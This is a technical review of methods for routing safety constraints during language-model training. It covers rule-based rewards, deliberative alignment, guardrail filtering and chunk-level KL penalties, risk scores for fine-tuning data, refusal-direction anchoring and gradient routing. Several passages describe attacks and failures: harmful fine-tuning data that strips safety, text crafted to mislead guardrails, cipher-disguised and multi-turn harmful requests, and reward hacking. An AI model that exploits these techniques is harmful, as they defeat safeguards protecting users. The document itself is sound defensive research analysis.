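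Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, described OpenAI's approach in more detail and tested it. They used a moderation model to help select 6,700 conversations, including harmless and borderline ones. Each conversation's category determined the ideal type of response. Some requests called for a brief, flat refusal, while requests about methods of self-harm called for a gentler refusal that acknowledged the user's distress. The ideal response was an answer when the user asked the model to classify hateful text, a request that mentions harmful material without asking for more of it.

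The type of response then determined the rules. A language model estimated the probability that each of about 20 statements was true of a response, for example that it contained a short apology or criticised the user. The total reward for a response $c$ to prompt $p$ was

$$R_{\text{tot}}(p,c)=R_{\text{rm}}(p,c)+\sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(p,c)$$

Here $R_{\text{rm}}$ is the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness, the $\phi_i$ are mostly these probabilities, and the $w_i$ are weights. Mu and colleagues generated four responses of different quality for each prompt and fitted the weights so that the total reward ranked the responses correctly. Llama 2's formula replaces one reward with another, whereas this one adds rule-based terms to the helpfulness reward. When they dropped the helpfulness reward on the safety prompts, needless refusals rose slightly.

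They compared the method with training on helpfulness data alone and with training on that data plus human ratings of responses to the same safety prompts. The first two columns come from human evaluators. The last column shows an automatic measurement on 790 unsafe prompts that real users had sent to chatbots.

| Safety training | No disallowed content | Harmless prompts answered | No disallowed content, real unsafe prompts |
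|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.6% | 98.1% | 69.3% |
| Human ratings | 100.0% | 84.7% | 99.8% |
| Category rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 96.0% |

The researchers prefer the rules because they give the best balance, measured by F1 score (the harmonic mean of the first two columns). But the model with no safety training also scores higher on this measure than the model trained on human ratings, 95.8 to 91.7. On the real unsafe prompts, the model trained with rules produced disallowed content about 4% of the time, compared with about 0.2% for the model trained on human ratings. The gap was smaller but in the same direction when measured with two other automatic classifiers. A developer who cares most about dangerous requests could reasonably choose the human ratings.

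The number of examples with each label also mattered. The gentler refusals were poor at first, when prompts calling for them were about a quarter as common as prompts calling for an answer. Making the two groups roughly equal in size improved the style of the refusals without reducing safety.

### A dataset as the label

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a simpler method, used to train a model that reasons at length before answering. Every general prompt belonged to either a safety dataset or a helpfulness dataset, and the dataset determined which reward model scored the response. For prompts in mathematics, coding and logic, rule-based checks scored the response instead. The safety reward model was trained on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe, and the helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of responses.

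The safety model scored the reasoning and the final answer together, while the helpfulness model scored only the final answer, so that its scores would interfere less with the reasoning. Dangerous reasoning could therefore lower the reward only on prompts from the safety dataset. The published formula also has no counterpart to Llama 2's threshold, so an unsafe answer to a helpfulness prompt receives no safety score.

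In the second and last round of reinforcement learning, the developers included general prompts only in the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training against these reward models led to *reward hacking*, in which a model finds ways to score well without giving better answers. They rate the finished model's own safety as moderate, about level with GPT-4o, and recommend adding a separate risk-control system.

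### A policy for each category

OpenAI's reasoning models learn from the text of the safety policies. In *Deliberative alignment* (2024), training starts with a model that has had no safety data. For each safety prompt, OpenAI inserts the specification for that prompt's category and has the model reason about it and respond. A reward model with access to the policy filters out bad examples. OpenAI then deletes the specification from the prompt and trains the model on the reasoning and the response, so the model has to learn the policy's content. Finally, OpenAI uses the same reward model for reinforcement learning. The method closely resembles Meta's context distillation with templates, but it uses a detailed policy and reasoning that refers to it.

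Using only one category's policy keeps the prompt short. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) points out that a comprehensive policy makes the context long and slow to process, and that the model may miss the relevant instruction.

The router's label is available only during training, so the trained model has to work out which policy applies to a user's prompt. In OpenAI's example, a user asks in a simple letter-substitution cipher how to take payments for a pornography site without the police tracing them. The model o1 decodes the message in its reasoning, identifies it as a request for help with wrongdoing, and refuses. In OpenAI's tests, o1 resisted more attacks than GPT-4o and refused fewer harmless prompts, but the two models differ in too many ways to attribute these results to the category-specific policies alone.

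Developers can also teach some of the policy before these examples. In 2026, Anthropic described "model spec midtraining" on its Alignment Science blog. This extra stage teaches a model its specification before fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour. In tests of models acting as agents, midtraining followed by fine-tuning reduced the rate of harmful conduct from 68% to 5% for one 32-billion-parameter model and from 54% to 7% for another. Fine-tuning modelled on OpenAI's deliberative alignment left the rates at 48% and 14%, but it copied only the supervised stage of that method, so the comparison doesn't show how the full method would have performed.

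### Five rules for each comparison

In *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) chose rules separately for each pair of responses, rather than applying the same rules to every prompt in a category. They had GPT-4 write 400 safety rules, then reduced these to 100 using a statistical method that favours dissimilar items. Applying all 100 to every pair is slow, and most are irrelevant to a given prompt.

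To find the important rules, they took about 5,000 safety-related prompts from real conversations and collected responses from six models. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored every response from 0 to 1 on all 100 rules. For a prompt $x$ with responses $A$ and $B$, the value of rule $i$ is

$$|\psi_i(A)-\psi_i(B)|+\gamma\,\text{sim}(x,u_i)$$

where $\psi_i$ is the score under the rule, $\text{sim}(x,u_i)$ measures how close the rule's text is in meaning to the prompt, and $\gamma$ sets how much that counts. The five rules with the highest values are the *critical rules*. The table shows an invented example with four rules, $\gamma=0.5$, and a question about putting out a fire at work.

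| Rule | Response A | Response B | Difference | Similarity to prompt | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives correct emergency advice | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.00 |
| Does not encourage needless risks | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.70 |
| Is polite | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.50 |
| Contains no sexual harassment | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

If the method can use only two rules, it picks the first two, and response A wins with an average score of 0.85 to B's 0.35. With all four rules, A still wins, but only by 0.80 to 0.65, because politeness favours B and the harassment rule doesn't distinguish the responses. The researchers also prove, in a simplified model without the similarity term, that choosing the rules on which the two responses' scores differ most gives the most information about the true preference. In practice, a large difference helps only if the rule is relevant to which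 response is safer, and the similarity term roughly checks this.

Li and colleagues needed to score all 100 rules only to produce training labels. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model, the Rule Adapter, on 63,000 labelled comparisons to predict the five critical rules directly. For each of 1,000 new comparisons, the Rule Adapter selected five rules and the large Llama model scored both responses on them. The researchers labelled the response with the higher average as preferred, then trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on these preferences.

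They tested that reward model on 740 pairs of responses from RewardBench, a benchmark in which one response in each pair is known to be better. The next table compares it with reward models trained on the same data but using other ways of choosing rules. "Should refuse" covers one of the benchmark's groups of questions that models should not answer, and "should answer" covers harmless questions that contain alarming words.

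| Rules used to label the data | Overall | Should refuse (136 pairs) | Should answer (250 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five chosen by the Rule Adapter | 95.1% | 91.2% | 93.2% |
| Five at random for each pair | 93.3% | 79.9% | 95.4% |
| Five at random, the same for all pairs | 92.9% | 77.2% | 96.0% |
| All 100 | 93.9% | 81.6% | 95.6% |
| Five chosen by GPT-4 | 92.8% | 75.7% | 96.4% |

The adapter has the best overall score, but most of its advantage comes from one group of questions. Compared with using all 100 rules, it correctly judged about 13 more of the 136 "should refuse" pairs and about 6 fewer of the 250 "should answer" pairs. Its rules may simply have made the reward model favour refusals. When Li and colleagues relabelled 5,000 pairs from an existing dataset of human preferences, the "should refuse" score rose from 72.8% to 90.1% and the "should answer" score fell from 94.0% to 89.6%.

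Training two small Llama models against the new reward model raised one's average score on a separate safety test from 54.2 to 56.8 and the other's from 76.7 to 77.4. The new reward model was not compared with one built from random or fixed rules, so it is unclear how much the choice of rules contributed. The adapter returns five rules even when the responses differ in only one respect. Li and colleagues suggest instead using every rule on which the responses differ by more than a set threshold, though this would make the number of ratings unpredictable.

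### What a category label cannot express

Many harmful requests fit more than one category. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, OpenAI noted that bias, misinformation and harmful content, all on its list of harms, are often intertwined. *STAR-1* (2025), a dataset for safety-training reasoning models, assigns each request one or more of eight categories and pairs it separately with the policy for each. A request in two categories therefore produces two examples, neither of which shows how to reconcile the two policies. The labels can also be too narrow. One request, for a deceptive email to steal banking details, is labelled only as privacy and personal data, although it is just as much a request for help with fraud.

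A label on the prompt also gives little information about how much detail would make an answer dangerous. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two requests for the same information about igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance. One reads like an engineering problem, and the other suggests bad intent slightly more. OpenAI's o3, which had learned either to comply or to refuse, answered the first in full and refused the second.

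For GPT-5, OpenAI moved the decision from the request to the response. Each safety-related prompt still has one category with its own specification, but the reward is now the product $h\cdot s$, where $h$ is the response's helpfulness and $s$ is its compliance with the specification, both from 0 to 1. Suppose a full set of instructions gets $h=1$ and $s=0.1$, a flat refusal gets $h=0.1$ and $s=1$, and general advice with safe alternatives gets $h=0.6$ and $s=1$. The rewards are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.6, so training favours the general advice. The safety score affects the reward at every level, unlike on Llama 2's untagged prompts.

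Yuan and colleagues tested this on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users, with two models that differed only in their safety training. The new reward made responses safer when a request could serve either good or bad purposes, and about equally safe otherwise. On malicious prompts, the helpfulness of safe responses rose by more than one point on a four-point scale because the model offered alternatives instead of just refusing. The method still needs a router to decide which prompts are safety-related and which specification to use. If the router applies the privacy specification to a request for a fraudulent email, a response that reveals no personal data could get a high safety score and still help the fraudster.

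Harm that emerges over several messages is harder to label. Someone might ask which common medicines are dangerous together, then which of them are easy to buy, then which has no taste. Each question could be innocent, and a classifier that reads only the first or only the last would probably label it safe. Labelling the whole conversation as harmful would catch the last question, but it could also train the model to refuse the first, which a worried parent might ask.

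One response is to label each request together with the messages before it. The safety data of Mu and colleagues consist of conversations that end with a user's message, so the ideal response can depend on what came earlier. The American company Reflection went further with its first open-weight model, described in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Safety tasks made up a fixed 5% of the reinforcement learning mixture. They ranged from harmless to harmful and included long conversations, attempts to bypass the model's safeguards, and tasks in which the model acts as an agent, which chat-only safety data would leave out. A judge scored the responses in context. On average across conversation turns and types of harm, the model refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and complied with 81.5% of harmless ones.

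## Can a risk score decide where the constraint applies during fine-tuning?

Some companies let customers fine-tune a safety-trained model on their own examples. The company wants the fine-tuned copy to be about as safe as the original, but the customer may have included harmful examples, by accident or on purpose. Because the company didn't write the data, it has no trusted labels like those in the previous section. The router therefore has to rely on a *risk score*, a number computed from the data itself.

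### Dropping the flagged examples

The simplest router is a guardrail model that reads each prompt-response pair and drops those that look unsafe, leaving the rest for training as usual. *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* tests this in the worst case, where every uploaded example is harmful. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, and had GPT-4o judge its responses to AdvBench, a set of harmful requests. The original model responded safely to 90.2% of them. After ten passes over the harmful data, that fell to 3.3%, although the model's score on a general knowledge test hardly changed.

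Filtering the data with the Granite Guardian guardrail raised the share of requests the model answered safely to 79.2%. The guardrail missed only 3% of the harmful examples, but fine-tuning on just those examples still lowered the share by 11 points. Meta's Llama Guard missed 18%, and the resulting model responded safely to 56.4% of the requests. Text crafted to mislead a guardrail sharply raised its miss rate, and filtering then gave little protection.

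Filtering also keeps or removes whole examples. If a response is harmless for three paragraphs and dangerous in the fourth, the model trains on all of it or none of it.

### Scoring a response as it unfolds

As the first section explained, *Shape it Up!* applies the guardrail to unfinished responses, here in chunks of five tokens. The guardrail's outputs for the words "safe" and "unsafe" give the probability $V_k$ that the text up to the end of chunk $k$ is safe, and the loss is

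$$L=\sum_k\Big[V_k\,\ell_{\text{task},k}+(1-V_k)\,\lambda\,\ell_{\text{KL},k}\Big]$$

where $\ell_{\text{task},k}$ and $\ell_{\text{KL},k}$ are the task loss and the KL penalty on chunk $k$, the reference is the original model, and $\lambda$ is 0.5.

Suppose a customer's example asks how door locks work, and the response begins with an explanation but turns into advice on burgling a neighbour. The table gives invented scores for four chunks. For the last column, suppose each chunk contains a token that the original model gives a probability of 10%, and training continues on that token alone until the loss stops falling.

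| Chunk | $V_k$ | Weight on task loss | Weight on KL penalty | Token's final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describes the pins inside a lock | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.010 | nearly 100% |
| Explains how a key lifts them | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.025 | nearly 100% |
| Turns to the neighbour's door | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.350 | 44% |
| Advises on getting in unnoticed | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.475 | 17% |

The model learns the harmless half almost as it would in ordinary training. It learns much less of the last chunk, but still a little. In the third chunk, the guardrail scores the text as probably unsafe, yet the token becomes more than four times as likely as before. The penalty is also zero when training starts, because the model is identical to the reference, so the penalty can only counteract a change that has already begun.

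A larger $\lambda$ would strengthen that pull but did not reliably help. In one experiment, safe responses on AdvBench fell from 95.0% to 82.1% when the researchers raised $\lambda$ from 0.5 to 2.

The next table compares the method with filtering on four kinds of fine-tuning data. Both use Granite Guardian. In the last two rows, the provider also has trusted examples of safe behaviour to mix in. Each figure is the percentage of safe responses on AdvBench, where the original model scored 90.2%.

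| Fine-tuning data | No defence | Filtering | Chunk scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only harmful examples | 3.3 | 79.2 | 89.4 |
| School mathematics, 5% replaced by harmful examples | 4.2 | 55.2 | 95.0 |
| Harmful examples and safe examples | 68.7 | 99.2 | 99.6 |
| Mathematics, harmful and safe examples, 9:1:1 | 89.5 | 94.2 | 97.5 |

The method is most useful to a provider that has no safe data. If the provider has safe data, filtering is simpler and comes within about three points of the method. Neither defence hurt the customer's task. In the second row, the model answered 36.4% of the mathematics test correctly with chunk scores, 34.7% with filtering and 33.0% with no defence.

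The second row is odd at first sight because filtering did worse on data that were 95% mathematics than on entirely harmful data. The mathematics examples may have eroded safety themselves, although it's hard to be sure without a run on mathematics alone. The chunk method must have prevented this mainly by penalising the harmful examples, because the guardrail scores mathematics as almost perfectly safe. That penalty kept the model's responses to harmful prompts close to the original model's. Filtering removes those prompts, so they can't be used this way.

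This also means a customer whose data contain nothing harmful supplies no anchors. *Shape it Up!* does not seem to test that case, where a provider with no safe data fine-tunes only on an ordinary task.

Choosing where to apply the penalty mattered. Deep Token, an earlier method, applies a strong penalty to the first few tokens of a response, whatever they contain. It reached 51.5% on the harmful data. On the mathematics mixture, it gave no protection and cut the mathematics score to 12.4%. It did much better on Llama 2, for which its developers had tuned the settings, so part of the gap may come from poor settings on the newer model.

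### Does a better guardrail help?

With filtering, guardrails that missed more examples produced less safe models. The researchers report a weaker version of this pattern for chunk scores, but their figures don't match that claim.

| Guardrail | Harmful examples missed | Safe responses with chunk scores |
|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian, 2 billion parameters | 3% | 89.4% |
| Granite Guardian, 8 billion parameters | 3% | 85.6% |
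| Llama Guard, 1 billion parameters | 15% | 87.9% |
| Llama Guard, 8 billion parameters | 18% | 90.2% |

The guardrail with the most misses gave the safest model. The paper also cites a decline of only 3.84 points with weaker guardrails, but that is the difference between the two Granite models, which have the same miss rate. This suggests that the method hardly depends on the miss rate within this range. This may be because the miss rate is based on verdicts on complete responses, while training uses graded scores for partial ones. A response that the guardrail judges safe once complete can still contain low-scoring chunks.

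Scoring smaller chunks of text takes longer. On eight GPUs, scoring 100 harmful examples took about 26 seconds with five-token chunks and nearly two minutes token by token.

### What the theorem guarantees

*Shape it Up!* also offers a theorem, which limits how harmful the fine-tuned model can become. Let $\text{Harm}(\pi)$ be the probability that model $\pi$ gives a harmful response to a prompt drawn from some collection $\mathcal D$. The theorem states that

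$$\text{Harm}(\pi_\theta)\;\le\;\text{Harm}(\pi_{\text{ref}})+\sqrt{2\,\varepsilon_{\text{KL}}}+\delta(M)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the fine-tuned model and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the original. The quantity $\varepsilon_{\text{KL}}$ is the KL divergence between their distributions over whole responses, averaged over all the prompts in $\mathcal D$, and $\delta(M)$ is the guardrail's worst-case miss rate on chunks of length $M$. The researchers conclude that harm can grow by at most a term that the penalty controls plus a term for guardrail errors.

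The guardrail term is unnecessary. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, says that two distributions with KL divergence $K$ can't differ by more than $\sqrt{K/2}$ in the probability they give to any event. If the event is "the response is harmful", averaging over prompts gives

$$\text{Harm}(\pi_\theta)\;\le\;\text{Harm}(\pi_{\text{ref}})+\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\text{KL}}/2}$$

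The averaging step works because the average of square roots is never larger than the square root of the average. The resulting bound is tighter than the theorem's because $\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\text{KL}}/2}$ is half of $\sqrt{2\,\varepsilon_{\text{KL}}}$ and it has no guardrail term. The paper's proof includes this bound as an intermediate step, with the looser constant, and then adds $\delta(M)$.

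So the inequality holds for any two models, however they were trained, and it applies to the undefended model as much as to the protected one. The undefended model's safe responses on AdvBench fell from 90.2% to 3.3%. Harm therefore rose by 0.869, and the bound implies only that $\varepsilon_{\text{KL}}$ on those prompts must be at least $2\times0.869^2$, or about 1.5.

A guarantee for the method would have to show that minimising its loss keeps $\varepsilon_{\text{KL}}$ small. The paper has a lemma for this:

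$$\varepsilon_{\text{KL}}\;\le\;\frac{\mathbb E[L]}{\lambda\,\tau_{\min}}$$

where $\tau_{\min}$ is the smallest value of $1-V_k$ on any chunk. The penalty has to have some weight everywhere for this to be useful, and the method deliberately gives it almost none on safe text. If one chunk of a mathematics solution scores 0.999, then $\tau_{\min}$ is at most 0.001, and with $\lambda=0.5$ the limit on $\varepsilon_{\text{KL}}$ is at least 2,000 times the loss.

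The lemma also treats two different measurements as the same. The loss compares the models at points within the customer's responses, whereas $\varepsilon_{\text{KL}}$ compares them on the fine-tuned model's own responses to every prompt in $\mathcal D$. If the customer uploads mathematics and $\mathcal D$ consists of harmful requests, the loss contains no direct information about $\varepsilon_{\text{KL}}$.

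The theorem's bound also becomes uninformative if the guardrail misses a single harmful chunk. The method computes scores deterministically, so the guardrail either catches a given harmful chunk or misses it. Because the guardrail term $\delta(M)$ is the worst case over all harmful chunks, one miss makes it equal to 1, and the theorem then only bounds a probability by a number greater than 1.

A provider could still check the model after fine-tuning by sampling responses to harmful prompts and estimating the KL divergence from the original model. A value of 0.02 would mean that the rate of harmful responses to such prompts had risen by at most 10 percentage points. In practice, the check may rarely give a useful bound, because the divergence adds up over a response. An average of 0.01 per token over 200 tokens gives 2, which is too high for the bound to limit harm.

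### Scoring whole batches

*Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) scores batches of training examples rather than individual ones, using either a judge model or a classifier that reads the model's internal activations. Models usually train on several examples at once, so a score for each batch fits easily into the training loop, but it makes the router less precise. Suppose one example in a batch of eight has a risk of 0.96 and the others have 0.02 each. If the batch gets the average, 0.14, a penalty scaled by that score has little effect on the harmful example. If it gets the maximum, the seven harmless examples are wrongly treated as high-risk.

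A classifier that reads activations adds little computation, because the model has to compute them anyway. But a judge, a guardrail and a classifier for harmful intent all detect harmful content in the data, which may not be a good indicator of where the constraint is needed.

### Harmless text that erodes safety

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, fine-tuned chat models on Dolly and Alpaca, two collections of ordinary instructions and answers. They tracked how the parameters moved during training and compared this movement with two directions. The *danger direction* is the change in parameters caused by fine-tuning the same model on 3,000 unsafe examples. The *safety direction* is the change caused by training it to prefer safe responses to unsafe ones.

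In every combination of three models and two datasets, ordinary fine-tuning moved the parameters steadily along the danger direction and hardly at all along the safety direction. The loss of safety was not proportional to this movement. With Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, the parameters first moved about six units while a safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. The movement then slowed, but the score dropped below 1. An example that does little damage early in training could therefore do much more later, so a risk score computed once, before training, may not stay accurate.

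Wang and colleagues turned these directions into a score for individual examples, called SQSD. They compute the change that one training step on example $z$ would make to each weight matrix $m$ and scale this change to length 1, giving $u_m(z)$. The score is

$$\text{SQSD}(z)=\sum_m\Big[u_m(z)\cdot\hat V_{\text{danger},m}-u_m(z)\cdot\hat V_{\text{safety},m}\Big]$$

where the two $\hat V$ are the directions, also scaled to length 1. In a model with a single matrix of two entries, let the danger direction be $(1,0)$ and the safety direction $(0,1)$. An example whose scaled update is $(0.6,-0.8)$ gets a score of $0.6+0.8=1.4$. Another, with $(0.6,0.8)$, moves the model just as far toward danger but gets $0.6-0.8=-0.2$, because it also moves the model toward safety.

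The risk score resembles the gradient comparison in the report's first section, but it uses the effect of thousands of harmful examples instead of a single test example. By the same kind of approximation, a high score means roughly that a harmful version of the model would assign a higher probability to the example's response than a safer version would. Scaling the scores makes this interpretation inexact, but without scaling, they favoured short responses and lost most of their predictive power.

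To test the score, Wang and colleagues ranked 5,000 ordinary examples by risk, split them into five groups of 1,000, and fine-tuned a separate model on each. The table gives the percentage of harmful responses from Qwen3-8B after training on each group of Dolly examples. The first two rows use danger directions from two collections of unsafe examples, BeaverTails and Aegis. The third row uses a cost model, like the one in Safe RLHF, to score how harmful each example's text is. The last row uses LARF, which compares the model's internal activations on each example with those on known safe and unsafe examples.

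| Ranking by | Riskiest | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Safest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQSD (BeaverTails) | 71.27 | 29.45 | 10.18 | 7.27 | 2.55 |
| SQSD (Aegis) | 45.27 | 28.36 | 15.45 | 4.55 | 2.73 |
| Harmful content | 59.82 | 14.91 | 4.55 | 13.82 | 5.45 |
| LARF | 84.18 | 70.91 | 12.73 | 18.91 | 1.09 |

Fine-tuning on one set of a thousand ordinary examples could produce a model that gave harmful responses to 71% of the test questions, while another thousand from the same collection could produce one that did so for under 3%. A filter that removes only overtly harmful text would probably have kept both sets.

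An example's content is still more informative than this suggests. The group that the cost model ranked riskiest was nearly as damaging as SQSD's, even though all the examples were supposedly harmless. Over three models and two datasets, the gap between the riskiest and safest groups averaged 43.8 points for the cost model and 49.9 for SQSD. SQSD's advantage also depends on which unsafe examples it uses as its reference for danger. Its average gap is 55.3 points with BeaverTails but 44.5 with Aegis, barely above the cost model's 43.8.

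SQSD's advantage is clearer in ordering the middle groups. Harm fell from each group to the next in 10 of 12 tests of SQSD, but in only one of six tests of the cost model. This ordering matters if a provider wants to set a penalty strength for each example rather than just remove the worst ones. LARF beat SQSD on the data in the table but had almost no predictive value for Llama 2, where its riskiest group led to 1.3% harmful responses and its safest to 1.6%.

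Scores also carried over between models. Scores from the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model put all five groups in the right order for a version four times as large, so a provider could score data on a smaller model than the one it fine-tunes. Scores from Qwen also ordered the groups correctly for Llama 3.1, but even the fifth of the data scored safest led to 28% harmful responses. A low score is relative to the rest of the data, so it doesn't mean an example is safe.

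To use the score, a provider has to train a harmful version of its model, train a safer one, and run a pilot fine-tuning to find a point at which the model is sensitive to the danger direction. With a less sensitive starting point, harm in the riskiest group fell from 71% to 38%, which means the score was finding fewer of the dangerous examples. In three of the 12 tests, the researchers replaced the most sensitive starting point with another because its scores failed to predict the damage, so the results probably somewhat overstate how well the score works. A provider with a new dataset would not know in advance which starting point predicts best.

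The training settings also make harmless data look more dangerous. For this test, Wang and colleagues used ten times the learning rate of their earlier runs to cause more damage. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) argue that poor settings cause much of the safety loss usually blamed on harmless data. They cut unsafe responses from 16% to about 5% by choosing a suitable learning rate, batch size and number of steps. A provider should probably try that before building a risk score, because it needs no router. Some examples may still be riskier than others under good settings, so the ranking could still be useful, but the differences could be much smaller.

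### Where to measure the model's behaviour

So far, Wang and colleagues have used SQSD only to rank data, not to control a constraint. The obvious next step would be to use it as the risk score in a *Shape it Up!*-style loss. But if a harmless recipe got a high score, a KL penalty on its tokens would stop the model from learning the recipe and would not directly protect how the model responds to harmful requests. The penalty would protect those responses only to the extent that they depend on the same parameters as the recipe.

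Du, Fan and colleagues (2025) studied a constraint with this weakness in *Anchoring Refusal Direction*. At each layer of a model, they calculated the *refusal direction* by subtracting the average activation on harmless instructions from the average on malicious ones. Earlier work had found that increasing a model's activations along this direction produces refusals, and that removing the activations' component along it makes the model comply. Du and colleagues found that the direction shifts during fine-tuning, most in the first pass over the data.

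ProCon measures how far each training token's activation lies along the original refusal direction before fine-tuning, then penalises any change in that value. The penalty applies to every training example, but nearly all of the examples are harmless, so it can only detect changes that show up on harmless text.

A penalty measured only on harmless prompts can miss changes that affect only malicious ones. In a small example, the position along the refusal direction is $w_1$ for a harmless prompt and $w_1+w_2$ for a malicious one. If fine-tuning lowers $w_2$ by 2, malicious prompts move two units away from refusal, but harmless prompts don't move, so the penalty stays at zero. With even one malicious prompt in the data, the penalty would oppose the change.

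Du and colleagues make a similar argument using Fisher information, which measures how strongly a model's output responds to a change in its parameters. They argue that Fisher information is small along the refusal direction when all the data lie on one side, which weakens the constraint. To address this, they added 1,000 safety examples to about 16,700 examples of reasoning and ordinary dialogue. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, averaged over six sets of attacks, some of which were disguised requests. An attack counts as a success unless the reply contains a stock refusal phrase.

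| Training | Llama 2, harmless data | Llama 2, with 100 harmful examples added | Llama 3, harmless data |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 61.2 | 67.1 | 71.3 |
| Safety examples only | 35.3 | 46.4 | not reported |
| Constraint only | 28.8 | 56.0 | 62.7 |
| Both | 17.0 | 21.6 | 12.5 |

On Llama 3, the constraint achieved little by itself but worked well when combined with safety examples. This is weaker support for the argument than it appears, because safety examples also teach refusal directly, and only a run on those examples alone could separate the two effects.

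The Llama 2 results allow a better test. On harmless data, the safety examples alone cut successful attacks by 42%, and the constraint alone cut them by 53%. If each had the same proportional effect when combined, 16.6% of attacks would still succeed, which is almost exactly the measured figure, so there is no sign that the examples made the constraint stronger. With 100 harmful examples in the data, the same calculation gives 38.8%, but the measured figure was 21.6%, so the two did reinforce each other, as expected from the argument.

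The timing of the constraint also matters. Du and colleagues tried a constraint about ten times as strong for only the first part of training, when the refusal direction shifts fastest, followed by ordinary fine-tuning. Without safety examples, this reduced the rate of successful attacks on Llama 3 from 62.7% to 37.9%, so narrow data only partly explained the poor result. With the safety examples, the same schedule reduced the rate to 9.2%, compared with 5.7% before fine-tuning, and the model kept nearly all of its gain on the reasoning task.

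## Can labelled data be confined to separate parts of the network?

A penalty can limit how far training moves a model, but every example still updates the same parameters, so spillover remains possible. With *gradient routing*, Cloud and colleagues' method from the first section, the developer specifies which parameters each example may change. The developer can let text on a dangerous topic update only one small block of parameters, then delete that block after training.

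### How gradient routing works

Training computes the gradient by working backwards through the network from the loss. Gradient routing multiplies the gradient, at chosen points, by a number that depends on the example. A 1 lets the gradient through and a 0 blocks it. The forward computation stays the same, so the whole network still contributes to the prediction, but only part of it learns from the example.

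Cloud and colleagues first tried this on a network that compresses pictures of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then redraws them. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to the first 16 numbers and the digits 5 to 9 to the last 16, and added a penalty that kept the numbers small. A second network, trained to redraw every digit from the last 16 numbers alone, could draw 5 to 9 but produced almost the same picture for every digit from 0 to 4.

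In language models, routing labelled words also affected unlabelled ones. In a model with 303 million parameters, the researchers routed the word "California" to one of the numbers that carry information between layers. After training, the words most closely tied to that number also included Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, which the researchers had not routed.

They then routed 20 words related to virology to a block of neurons in a model with 700 million parameters. Deleting the block damaged the whole model, because the rest of the network had never learned to work without it. The loss rose by 1.69 on hazardous biology text and by 1.94 on ordinary web text. After a short repair on web text and some retraining on two biology examples, the loss was still 0.18 above its original level on biology but only 0.03 above it on web text, so the routing had partly separated the knowledge.

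### Selective Gradient Masking

Shilov and colleagues addressed this problem with Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM). A language model's layers contain *attention heads*, which pass information between words, and *MLP units*, which process the information at each word. In each layer of a model with 64 million parameters, they set aside one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 MLP units for the forget block. How the model trains on each example then depends on the example's label.

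| Text | Parameters used for the prediction | Parameters updated |
|---|---|---|
| Forget set | All | Forget block only |
| Unlabelled | All | All |
| Retain set | All except the forget block | All except the forget block |

The retain set teaches the rest of the model to work without the block.

SGTM also applies its mask at a different point. Cloud and colleagues blocked the gradients of *activations*, the values that units pass on during the computation, whereas SGTM computes every gradient normally and then discards the gradients for parameters that should not change.

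A network with five parameters shows why this matters. An early parameter $u$ feeds one unit in the forget block and one outside it, and the output is $v_fw_fu+v_rw_ru$. The forget block contains $u$, $w_f$ and $v_f$. Let $u=w_f=w_r=1$, $v_f=0.5$ and $v_r=-1$, and suppose the loss rises by one for each unit of output. The table gives the gradients on a forget example.

| Parameter | True gradient | Masking parameter gradients | Masking activation gradients |
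|---|---|---|---|
| $u$ (forget) | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| $w_f$ (forget) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $v_f$ (forget) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $w_r$ (retain) | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| $v_r$ (retain) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Masking the retain unit's activation cuts off part of the signal to $u$, so $u$ moves in the wrong direction. It also fails to stop $v_r$ from learning from the forget example. In the Wikipedia test described below, the older method finished training with losses that a model trained on filtered data had reached after 20% of its training.

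### Absorption

Masks apply only to labelled examples, so an unlabelled example of the target topic updates the whole model, including the parameters that the developer keeps. Cloud and colleagues found that much of what the model learns from these examples still ends up in the forget block, an effect they called *absorption*. They suggest that labelled examples first build useful features in the block, which then help to predict related unlabelled text and so leave less error for the other parameters to correct.

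Suppose a model gives the right Spanish word a probability of $1/(1+e^{-s})$, with $s=v_fw_f+v_rw_r$. If all four parameters are 0.1, an unlabelled Spanish example produces a gradient of about 0.05 on each. If labelled Spanish text has already raised $v_f$ and $w_f$ to 1.7, the probability is about 95%, and the same example produces a gradient of only 0.005 on $v_r$ and $w_r$. The gradient on $v_f$ and $w_f$ is 0.089, or 17 times as large, because each parameter's gradient is proportional to the size of the parameter it is multiplied by.

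Cloud and colleagues also tested DEMix, in which separate modules handle different kinds of text and only one runs at a time. Deleting the module for the target topic removed the topic only when every target example had a label. This supports the explanation that a module has to run on unlabelled text to absorb what the model learns from it.

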